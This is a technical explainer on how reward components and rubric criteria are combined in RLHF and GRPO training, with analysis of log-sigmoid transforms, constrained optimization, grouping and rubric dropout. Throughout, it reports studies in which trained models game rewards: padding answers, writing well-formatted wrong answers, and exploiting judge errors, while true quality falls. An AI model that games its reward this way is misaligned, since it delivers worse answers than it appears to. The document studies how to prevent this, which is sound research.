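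Search makes joint failure more serious because it selects the highest-scoring answers. Suppose nine judges have independent normal errors with variance 1, but all nine also overrate one answer in 1,000 by 5. The correlation between two judges' errors is only 0.024, and the nine judges are worth 7.5 independent ones. Putting the variance of their average score into the best-of-n formula suggests an overstatement of at most 1.4 for 1,000 draws. But 1,000 draws include at least one of the jointly overrated answers 63% of the time. If all the answers are equally good, such an answer nearly always wins when it is present, and the overstatement averages about 3.6 across all sets of 1,000 draws.

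The formula gives the wrong result because the rare shared error violates the assumption about tails. A developer who measured correlations on a few hundred ordinary answers would probably see no flawed answers and conclude that the judges were almost independent. The minimum rule would not help, because all nine judges overrate the same answer.

Some answers do fool many different judges. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten very short responses that contained no solution, using questions from five reasoning benchmarks. Both general-purpose models and models built to check answers accepted some of these responses as correct, at rates of up to 80%, even though the judges could compare each response with a reference answer. This shows that judges from different developers can share a weakness that ordinary answers would rarely expose. The maximum rate does not show how often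 all the judges would accept the same response to the same question.

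## Can different qualities be combined so that none pays for another's failure?

Developers can combine different qualities so that success on one barely makes up for failure on another, but they must first decide what level of each is good enough. A plain sum has no such standard, so an answer can fail at the main task and make up the points on other qualities, even if every component measures its quality perfectly.

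In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer mathematics problems, giving equal weight to correctness, format and length, each scored from 0 to 1. Over five steps of one training run, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 while accuracy fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three points. Putting the components on a common scale does not rule this out, because the rescaled scores are still added together, so high scores for format and length can make up for a low one for correctness.

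### From a sum to a logical AND

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) illustrates compensation with two answers that people compare with a reference answer on two qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. The balanced answer beats the reference with probability 0.9 on both qualities, while the unbalanced one beats it with probability 0.45 on one and 0.99 on the other.

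A reward model trained on comparisons expresses these probabilities as log-odds, so an answer's lead over the reference is log(p/(1 − p)). The balanced answer leads by 2.2 on each quality, for a total of 4.4. The unbalanced answer trails by 0.2 on one quality and leads by 4.6 on the other, so its total is also 4.4. Training on the sum rewards the two answers equally, although the unbalanced one will probably lose to the reference on one quality.

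Wang and colleagues derive a better rule from the developer's aim, which is an answer that is good on every quality. Call an answer good on quality i if people would prefer it to the reference, and let pᵢ be the probability of that. If the judgments on different qualities are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the answer is good on all K qualities with probability p₁ × … × p_K. The developer then wants a model that gives each answer a probability proportional to

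π₀(y|x) · (p₁ × … × p_K)^(1/β).

The optimal model under a KL penalty is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(R/β), so the two match if

R = log p₁ + … + log p_K.

Each pᵢ is the sigmoid of the answer's lead over the reference, 1/(1 + exp(−lead)). The developer therefore replaces each raw score with the logarithm of that sigmoid, called the log-sigmoid transformation, and adds the results.

The balanced answer is good on both qualities with probability 0.81, and the unbalanced one with probability 0.45. Relative to how often the starting model wrote each answer, training now favors the balanced one by 1.8 to 1 at β = 1 and by about 395 to 1 at β = 0.1. Under the raw sum, the ratio is 1 to 1 at every β.

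### What happens to high and low scores

| Lead over the reference | Chance of beating it | Transformed score | Value of a further raw point (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | −5.01 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.007 | 0.007 |

The slope of the transformed score equals 1 − p, the probability that the answer loses to the reference. The transformed score falls almost point for point with the raw score when the answer is well below the reference, and its gains shrink towards zero as the raw score rises above it. For the unbalanced answer, a small improvement on the weak quality counts 55 times as much as the same improvement on the strong one.

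The flat top also weakens the incentive to pursue extreme scores. Suppose one answer has a 0.99 chance of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 chance. At β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies it by only about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such answers apart.

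No transformed component can exceed zero, so a large gain on one quality can't produce a high total by itself. However many qualities are combined, the total can exceed −0.69 only if the answer beats the reference at least half the time on every one. But the transformation does not correct errors in the reward models, so if the harmlessness model mistakenly scores a dangerous answer well above the reference, that answer can still get a high total.

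### The experiments

Wang and colleagues trained a small model from Google's PaLM 2 family, using two 220-million-parameter reward models that had learned from Anthropic's public comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer counted as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities. As a baseline, they tried weighted sums of the raw scores with weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept the best.

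The transformed sum had a higher success rate than the raw sum, both in best-of-n with up to 191 draws and in reinforcement learning. It was already ahead when the trained model was still close to its starting point. Wang and colleagues attribute this early lead to how the scores are combined, because there is little overoptimization at that stage. As the model moved further from its starting point, the raw sum's success rate fell and the gap widened.

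They also trained on one reward at a time. With raw scores, the helpfulness reward led the model to write many lists, a habit that also persisted with the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues. The harmlessness reward led it to repeatedly advise seeing a doctor, therapist or lawyer. The transformation substantially reduced both habits.

The larger reward model is a weak check because it was trained on the same preference data as the two smaller ones and may share their errors. A separate PaLM 2 judge confirmed the results for single rewards, but the evidence for the combined results comes from the larger reward model.

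The log-sigmoid transformation did less well in an outside test on a single reward. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and had another model compare its answers with the starting model's, correcting for length. The trained model won 0.1% of comparisons after training on raw scores, 48% with the log-sigmoid transformation and 71% with a plain sigmoid, the method they propose. The log-sigmoid therefore prevented a collapse but produced no improvement. They argue that training is more stable when rewards are bounded, and the log-sigmoid has no lower bound.

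A plain sigmoid is a poor way to combine qualities, however, because it adds the probabilities themselves. An answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 therefore ties with one that has 0.5 and 0.5, whereas the log-sigmoid sum favors the second answer by 25 to 1 at β = 1. The plain sigmoid's lower limit may steady training, but it also keeps the penalty for complete failure on one quality small.

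### Independence and the choice of reference

The independence assumption matters little in the example with two qualities. However the judgments depend on each other, the balanced answer has a probability between 0.8 and 0.9 of being good on both, and the unbalanced answer has a probability between 0.44 and 0.45. The assumption matters more when there are more qualities. If an answer has a probability of 0.9 of being good on each of ten qualities, independence implies a probability of 0.35 of being good on all ten, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.9. Components that nearly duplicate each other are likely to cause trouble, because the sum counts the same failure twice.

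The reference matters more. If it is far too high, every answer falls on the nearly straight part of the curve, so the transformed sum behaves like the raw one. In the example, raising both references by eight points cuts the balanced answer's advantage from 1.8 to 1 to about 1.03 to 1. If the reference is far too low, every answer looks good enough, and lowering both by five points cuts the advantage to about 1.01 to 1.

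For harmlessness alone, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt. They chose lower references, mostly medians, when combining the two. They reasoned that the model would not reach the flat part of the curve too early, because pursuing both goals at once is harder. Using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than leaving the scores untransformed. This is unsurprising, since a reward model's zero point can differ from prompt to prompt.

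### Utility functions with thresholds

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, take their transformation from economics. The Inada conditions describe a good that is extremely valuable to someone who has almost none of it and nearly worthless to someone who already has plenty. For a component with score r and threshold τ, the transformed score is

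- b(r − τ) at or below the threshold
- [(r − τ + 1)^(1−γ) − 1] / (1 − γ) above it, or log(r − τ + 1) when γ = 1.

The constant b sets how steep the penalty for shortfalls is, and γ sets how quickly the benefit of gains levels off. A search over settings led to τ = 0, b = 2 and γ = 1. Maura-Rivero and colleagues transformed only the harmlessness score, then added the result to the raw helpfulness score.

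Suppose one answer scores −3 on harmlessness and 5 on helpfulness, and another scores 1 on both. Their raw sums are both 2. After the transformation, the harmful answer gets −1 and the other gets 1.7.

The logarithm has no upper limit, but it thins the tail. If a raw score exceeds x with probability x⁻³, its logarithm exceeds x with probability exp(−3x), which is no longer heavy-tailed. In the version they tested, high helpfulness can still make up for low harmlessness, because the helpfulness score is still linear. Offsetting a harmlessness score of −3 now takes six extra points of helpfulness instead of three.

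The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a larger Gemma model as the judge. The judge rated answers from the model trained on the transformed reward as more harmless than the baseline's in about 34% of comparisons and less harmless in 11%, with ties in the rest. Helpfulness was about even. The baseline model had learned to pad its answers. For example, its reply to a question about hot dog toppings named no toppings but included a disclaimer that it was not a doctor.

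The comparison gives the transformation an advantage, because Maura-Rivero and colleagues tuned its settings but left the baseline as an equally weighted sum. Their ablation suggests that the curve above the threshold contributed little. In the table, a tie with the baseline counts as half a win.

| Version | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Steeper penalty and flattened gains | 0.61 | 0.52 |
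| Steeper penalty only | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Flattened gains only | 0.57 | 0.27 |

With flattened gains only, the model tended to dodge questions.

### Multiplying, or taking the lowest score

OpenAI used a simpler rule in training GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes a reward for safety-related prompts that equals helpfulness times safety, each scored from 0 to 1. A seriously unsafe answer gets zero reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal would get little reward, so the helpfulness score also credits safe alternatives and well-explained refusals.

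In a controlled comparison, human reviewers rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, against 87% for a model trained to refuse. They found the new model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. This is good evidence for the training method as a whole but weak evidence for multiplying the two scores, because the method also changed the example answers the model learned from. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI did not report results for a version that added the scores instead.

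*C-MORAL* (2026) compares combination rules more directly, in molecule design. It reports that training on an average improved the easy properties but sacrificed others, including similarity to the original molecule. Non-linear combinations kept every property within its safe range. The comparison covers one task and 300 training steps.

The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes the strictest version, in which the reward is the lowest of three yes/no scores for format, length and diversity, so an answer must pass all three. With an ensemble, taking the minimum instead lets a single member that is not fooled keep the reward low. Tchebycheff scalarization, one of the methods listed in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), is a graded version that scores an answer by its largest weighted shortfall from a target. For rubrics,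 *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) groups criteria that must all be met together.

### Stopping at a set level

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, keep the component scores unchanged and adjust their weights during training. They look for each component's proxy point, the score beyond which raising that component lowers true quality. They then train the model to reach those points instead of the highest possible scores.

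In their most successful version, the model stays as close as possible to its starting point while each component's average score r̄ᵢ meets its threshold θᵢ. The training objective is

−KL + μ₁(r̄₁ − θ₁) + … + μ_K(r̄_K − θ_K).

The weights μᵢ are Lagrange multipliers that the algorithm adjusts during training. A weight rises while its component is below the threshold and falls once the component is above it. If the weight becomes negative, training pushes the component back down.

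They tested this on GPT-2, which wrote replies in everyday dialogues. One reward measured how much the wording of GPT-2's reply overlapped with a human reply, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other automatic text measures as a proxy for true quality. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose and then fell.

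Moskovitz and colleagues found that the two components' proxy points depended on each other. They fitted a surface to true quality as a function of both scores, and its peak was not where the two separate peaks would suggest. Thresholds taken from the joint peak worked better than those taken from the separate peaks. Constrained training then beat ordinary training with tuned fixed weights, and it stayed more stable over training three times as long. But maximizing the weighted sum with a cap on each component, perhaps the most obvious design, did worse than the other constrained methods, apparently because training became unstable.

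The constraint applies to the average over all answers, so safe answers can still offset unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. Suppose an answer is safe if its harm score is at most zero. Two answers with scores of −10 and 5 average −2.5, which satisfies the constraint even though the second answer is unsafe.

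Peng and colleagues instead penalize the average of max(harm, 0), so an especially safe answer can't offset an unsafe one. GPT-4 rated 72% of answers safe when the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca was trained this way, compared with 51% when it was trained with Safe RLHF, a well-known method that constrains average harm. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 69% and 46%. Helpfulness scores rose slightly under the new method and fell under Safe RLHF.

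Later work has mostly kept the limit on the average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) seeks a statistical guarantee that the trained model satisfies the constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) objects that a limit on every answer would make training brittle, because the worst violation would drive it. Peng and colleagues' penalty partly avoids this because it averages violations instead of taking the largest. If the harm model's errors are heavy-tailed, a few answers could still dominate that average.

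### The costs of forbidding compensation

Someone has to set the thresholds, and small errors can hurt the result. When Moskovitz and colleagues set theirs 10% too low, quality levelled off early, and when they set them 10% too high, training overoptimized the rewards. Finding the right levels required measurements of true quality, which are expensive if they come from people. They later searched for the thresholds within a single training run, but that search needed the same measurements. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used a version of the method that relied on a gold reward model to find the proxy point.

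A minimum level for a quality can be set at a percentile of the starting model's own scores, as Wang and colleagues did for helpfulness, without new human ratings. This standard is only relative, though, and a median answer from an unsafe model may be unsafe. Weighted sums also require a difficult choice, because the weights determine how much of one quality makes up for a loss in another. That may be harder to choose sensibly than a minimum level.

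In their work on mathematics rewards, Yuan and colleagues regularly raise the weight of any component that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving, instead of using thresholds. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, average accuracy on three benchmarks was 56% before training, 38% after training with fixed weights and 61% after training with adaptive weights. Format compliance was 70% with adaptive weights and 94% with fixed ones. Each update still uses a weighted sum, so a wrong answer can earn points for its format.

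A veto also lets one faulty component block good answers. If each of ten components independently fails 5% of good answers, a rule that requires all ten to pass rejects 40% of them. A developer can limit the damage by setting a minimum for each transformed score, but this also limits the penalty for an answer that really does fail badly. A developer can also reserve the veto for a few essential criteria. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion, and otherwise adds up the scores on the other criteria.

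Strict rules can also leave a model with little to learn from. Suppose an answer earns a reward only if it passes all five yes/no tests, and the model passes each test half the time, independently. Only one answer in 32 passes all five, so 60% of groups of 16 answers contain none that do. Every answer in such a group gets the same reward, so GRPO learns nothing from it. With ten tests, this happens in 98% of groups. A plain sum would still distinguish an answer that passes four tests from one that passes none.

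Graded scores reduce this problem, and adding their logarithms reduces it more than multiplying the scores. If safety is 0.1, raising helpfulness from 0.1 to 0.2 adds only 0.01 to the product of the two, but it adds 0.69 to the sum of their logarithms, the same as if safety were perfect. The log-sigmoid transformation therefore rewards progress on one quality while another is still failing.

Letting one quality make up for another is sometimes legitimate, because people willingly give up some of one for more of the other. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of an assistant booking a flight for Alice. The four options cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and take 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours, respectively. Each is the best choice at some exchange rate between money and time. A rule that capped the price at $3 and the duration at 3 hours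 would reject all four.

This objection is persuasive for price and time, but much weaker for a medical answer with a dangerous dosage, because clarity can't make up for the danger. A developer can handle both cases by setting firm minimums for the few qualities where failure is unacceptable and allowing trade-offs above them. How much of one quality to trade for another may still be unknown. For example, Alice says she wants the shortest flight but has usually booked cheap ones. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant consider every trade-off between the one her words suggest and the one her bookings suggest, and ask her before it books.

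## What happens when a model is trained on a sum of rubric criteria?

Training a model on a sum of rubric criteria tends to raise the criteria that are cheapest to satisfy, and in several experiments from 2026 the answers got worse while the score rose. The usual reward is a normalized weighted sum of yes/no verdicts:

R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_m s_m) / W

Here sᵢ is 1 if the judge finds that the answer meets criterion i and 0 if not, wᵢ is the criterion's weight, and W is the sum of the positive weights. Criteria for things an answer should avoid have negative weights. A common version clips the result between 0 and 1.

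### Why a sum favors cheap criteria

Let pᵢ be the probability that the model's answer meets criterion i. Leaving clipping aside, the expected reward is

(w₁p₁ + … + w_m p_m) / W,

so each increase in pᵢ pays at the fixed rate wᵢ/W, however hard it is to achieve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the paper that proposes a grouping method called ProRubric, gives a medical example. A correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can earn the same as a reminder to stay hydrated. The decision takes clinical reasoning that a small model often lacks, whereas the model can add the reminder to any answer.

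The dynamics of training push the same way. Under a large KL penalty, training raises independent components at a rate proportional to weight times variance. A yes/no criterion has variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is 0.25 if half of the answers meet it and about 0.02 if only 2% do. With equal weights, training initially raises the commonly met criterion about 13 times as fast. (When judges give continuous scores instead, equally weighted criteria can also contribute unequal gains, as Fan and colleagues found.)

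Yazdani and colleagues partly tested this. They sorted medical and science criteria into four bands each, by how rarely the untrained model met them. Their reward, which accounts for each criterion's difficulty, beat ordinary GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points in seven of the eight bands, including all the harder ones. That fits the idea that ordinary training neglects hard criteria, but it doesn't explain the improvement in one of the easy bands.

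The argument so far explains only why hard criteria improve slowly. Answers get worse if the easy additions also do harm, for example by burying an urgent referral under pages of general advice.

### A medical model that scored higher and answered worse

ProRubric trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, without a KL penalty, on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics. It then measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Coverage is the score on criteria written for each question, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physicians' criteria that training never used, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both, and a model from another family supplied the training reward.

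Averaged over three runs, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, and appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. With Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. After training, the 4B model wrote about four times as much as before. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever," it replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In a repeat with regular checkpoints, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps, when it fell from 55.8 to 35.9. It ended at 23.8.

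The incentive was already visible before training, when the team edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each edit changed the reward, in points out of 100. They compared the plain sum with two rewards that sort the criteria into a few groups and give points for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. One of these grouped rewards keeps the original wording of the criteria, and the other, ProRubric, rewrites each group as a short description.

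| Edit to the answer | Plain sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the plain sum, an answer could lose its most important advice, name one more item and still gain about six points, if the two effects are additive. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward by 22.7 points, more than naming another item did.

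### Same criteria, different aggregation

ProRubric uses two to five groups per question, which follow the phases of a consultation. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, it turned 32 criteria into four groups: recognizing an emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. Each group has a failure clause, a condition that cancels the group's points. For example, the emergency group fails if the answer presents the situation as non-urgent.

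The team trained further models to find out which change mattered. Each trained result is the average of three runs.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Plain sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Plain sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Plain sum, reweighted | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
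| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely changed appropriateness, so length alone does not explain the loss. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing the points for formatting and duplicates did not help either, perhaps because the model still earned a fixed number of points for each remaining easy criterion it met.

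Grouping changes that rate. Suppose group k carries a share v_k of the points, and the answer meets its criteria independently. The group's expected contribution is v_k times the product of the probabilities pⱼ for all its criteria. The reward for raising pᵢ is the derivative:

v_k × (product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group).

This equals v_k·P/pᵢ, where P is the product over the whole group, so within a group the rate is inversely proportional to how often the model already meets the criterion.

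Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria in two groups of five. In one group, the model meets each of four easy criteria 90% of the time and makes the right triage decision 10% of the time. Under the plain sum, a small increase in the probability of meeting any criterion raises the expected reward by 0.1 times that increase. Under grouping, the multiplier is 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 0.33, for the triage decision and 0.5 × 0.9³ × 0.1, or 0.04, for each easy criterion. As with the log-sigmoid transformation, progress on the weakest part now raises the reward most, here by nine times as much as equal progress on an easy criterion.

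The advantage shrinks if a group contains several hard criteria, because progress on one earns almost nothing while the others fail. This may be why deleting the key recommendation lowered the score so little even under grouping. The untrained model's answers probably failed most groups already, so there were few points to lose. When all the criteria were in a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compared had identical rewards and so provided no training signal.

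The product formula cannot be the whole explanation, though, because a single holistic score worked as well as ProRubric. To give that score, the judge read the entire checklist and rated the answer from 1 to 10. A judge giving an overall rating may also mark down rambling or irrelevance that no criterion mentions, so this control may change what the judge assesses as well as how the points combine. Grouping the original criteria is a cleaner test, and it recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, or about a third.

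No version in the table regained the untrained model's appropriateness. The team attributes the remaining loss to compensation between groups, whose points are still added together. But the single-group version has no other group from which to make up points, and it scored 36.9, the same as ProRubric, so most of the loss must have some other cause.

A strong KL penalty (β = 0.04) brought appropriateness under the plain sum back to 49.3 but removed two-thirds of the gain in coverage. Combining ProRubric with a weaker penalty (β = 0.01) was a better compromise, with appropriateness at 48.0 and coverage at 30.5.

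### How far the result extends

The size of the loss depends heavily on the judge. The table shows appropriateness according to three of them.

| Judge | Untrained | Plain sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

All three give the same order, which is good evidence that the loss is real. The loss is much smaller under Doubao-lite, which comes from the same family as the training judge and so may share the errors that training exploited. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with individual physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure), but it did worse on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). No physician graded the trained models' answers.

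Results in other subjects were mixed. The team scored answers in four domains on the same general criteria, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Domain | Plain sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In science, grouping the original criteria or scoring them holistically recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. Aggregation alone therefore explains little of the loss in science. Science criteria often require a full derivation, and naming an item earned nothing, but adding correct, unrequested material still raised the reward by 10.8 points.

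Writing tasks are the clearest exception. Unrequested material also scored well there, yet training on the plain sum improved the answers, and two judges who saw no rubric strongly preferred them. The reason is still open, but a reward for saying more may do less harm in tasks where readers want a fuller text.

### Failures that no criterion mentions

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) had reported a similar reversal four months earlier. The researchers attributed it to the contents of the rubrics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, and compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, to separate the effects of bad criteria from those of bad judging. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then evaluated the answers.

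The strong judge agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts. Even so, after medical training with this judge, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's scores rose by 1.1 points for completeness but fell by 0.9 for factual correctness, 1.1 for relevance and 2.9 for conciseness.

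Mahmoud and colleagues trace this to what the criteria ask for. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that forbid something or check whether claims are true carried only 8.6%. It is easy to list facts that an answer should include, but hard to list every way in which it could mislead or ramble. During training, satisfaction of the first kind of criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers nearly tripled in length and contained more false claims.

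They call this evidence correlational because they did not train on a rubric with more penalties. HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, with 22.5% of the weight on truth checks and prohibitions. On those questions, the same model's overall quality fell by 0.2 points instead of 1.0. This fits their explanation, although the questions also differ in other ways.

The ProRubric team objects that changing only the aggregation reduces the damage, but another of its experiments supports Mahmoud and colleagues. The team added one general criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Under the plain sum, this raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. Adding it to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The team does not count the new criterion as part of its method, because it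 closely matches what the physicians' criteria check. Still, the result suggests that a sum lets the model neglect a hard criterion and that an incomplete rubric does not penalize the padding that replaces it, so both explanations are partly right.

### Points the judge awards by mistake

A model can also gain points for a criterion it hasn't met if the judge credits it anyway. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as optimization that accumulates on the bias.

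Mahmoud and colleagues measured this by taking the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted since the last checkpoint and calculating the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The two judges made similar kinds of mistakes, though the weak one made about seven times as many. About 36% of the false credits came from accepting part of a compound requirement, 35% from treating something implied as stated, and 29% from accepting a related idea or merely a matching topic. *MetaRubric* (2026) addresses such mistakes by having the judge score three things for each criterion: whether the answer fulfills it correctly, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it.

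A second group of experiments shows that mistaken credit differs from compensation. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers on other benchmarks. In medicine, with the 8-billion-parameter model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

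Late in these runs, the training judge awarded 98% of the available points on the medical training questions and 95% in science. The model had few lost points to make up for, so compensation can explain little of the damage, which came mostly from wrong verdicts. According to the stronger judge, the training judge wrongly marked about 40% of all criteria as met on the new medical questions. Many late answers were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists.

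### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. They aim to stop any one criterion from rewarding the same shortcut every time.

Suppose an answer leads the group average by aᵢ weighted points on criterion i, and the developer drops each criterion independently with probability f. The answer's total lead then has

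- mean (1 − f)(a₁ + … + a_m)
- variance f(1 − f)(a₁² + … + a_m²).

With f = 0.5, an answer that leads by six points on one criterion keeps an average lead of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3. An answer that leads by one point on each of six criteria has the same average lead but a standard deviation of 1.2. Dropout thus makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion, without lowering it on average. Yang and colleagues offer this as intuition, not an established mechanism. Noise alone does not reverse the incentive to satisfy an easy criterion.

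Dropping half the criteria raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout, so dropout mainly slowed the later decline. In science, scores improved most on criteria requiring comparisons, limitations and impact, which a template alone can't satisfy.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria measure the same thing, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only one time in eight, so at least one usually remains and still rewards the shortcut. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and kept or dropped each group as a whole. They report that this improved the late score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

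These small differences are uncertain because almost every result comes from a single run. In the only setting with repeated runs, independent dropout scored 23.1% in one run and 26.2% in another. The reported 2.8-point advantage for dropping whole groups comes from that setting, but in the earlier pair of runs independent dropout was ahead by 1.1 points. The seven-point improvement in science is more convincing.

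Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the criteria on which the model's answers varied most. The resulting model scored 27.0% in medicine, compared with 28.2% for the model trained on the unmodified rubric. The difference could be due to chance, but the ProRubric team's reweighting failed too. Training already moves high-variance criteria fastest, so giving them extra weight could speed up the exploitation.

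### Criteria that depend on other criteria

Some criteria should count only if another criterion holds. An answer should get little credit for its use of evidence if its facts are wrong, and a penalty for omitting a medical disclaimer makes sense only if the answer gives medical advice. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes GEAR, a method that represents these dependencies as a graph. A language model creates the graph for each question before training.

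If a criterion has score p and depends on one other criterion with adjusted score q, its own adjusted score is

p × (q + (1 − q)λ),

where λ is the share of credit that remains when the condition fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that determines whether the criterion applies at all. With several prerequisites, the factors multiply. For example, suppose the judge gives an answer 0.9 for using evidence, and correct facts are a strong prerequisite. If the facts score 0.9, the evidence keeps 0.83 of a point, but if they score 0.1, it keeps only 0.25.

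Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different ways of combining criteria and compared average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks. The model scored 66.4 when trained on the plain sum, 72.6 with GEAR, and 64.0 with strict gating, which removes all credit when a condition fails. Each figure averages three runs. Results with a Llama model were similar, and GEAR kept most of its advantage when other evaluators graded the answers.

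Strict gating's poor result seems to conflict with the benefit of strict grouping in ProRubric. Judging errors are a likely reason for the difference. Under gating, one mistaken "no" on a prerequisite removes the points for everything that depends on it. When people had confirmed that a condition held, strict gating kept only 23% of the credit, compared with 65% for GEAR. ProRubric's judge gives a single verdict on a whole group, so separate errors have less chance to accumulate. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* uses a milder gate on essential criteria that lets an answer partly miss one of them but not two.

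A strict rule can also work better than partial credit. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), which trains models to follow detailed instructions, rewarding only answers that met every criterion led to a score of 58.1, compared with 53.6 for rewarding the fraction of criteria met and 55.7 for an equal mixture of the two. Instruction following suits an all-or-nothing rule because its benchmarks often count an answer as successful only if it follows every instruction.

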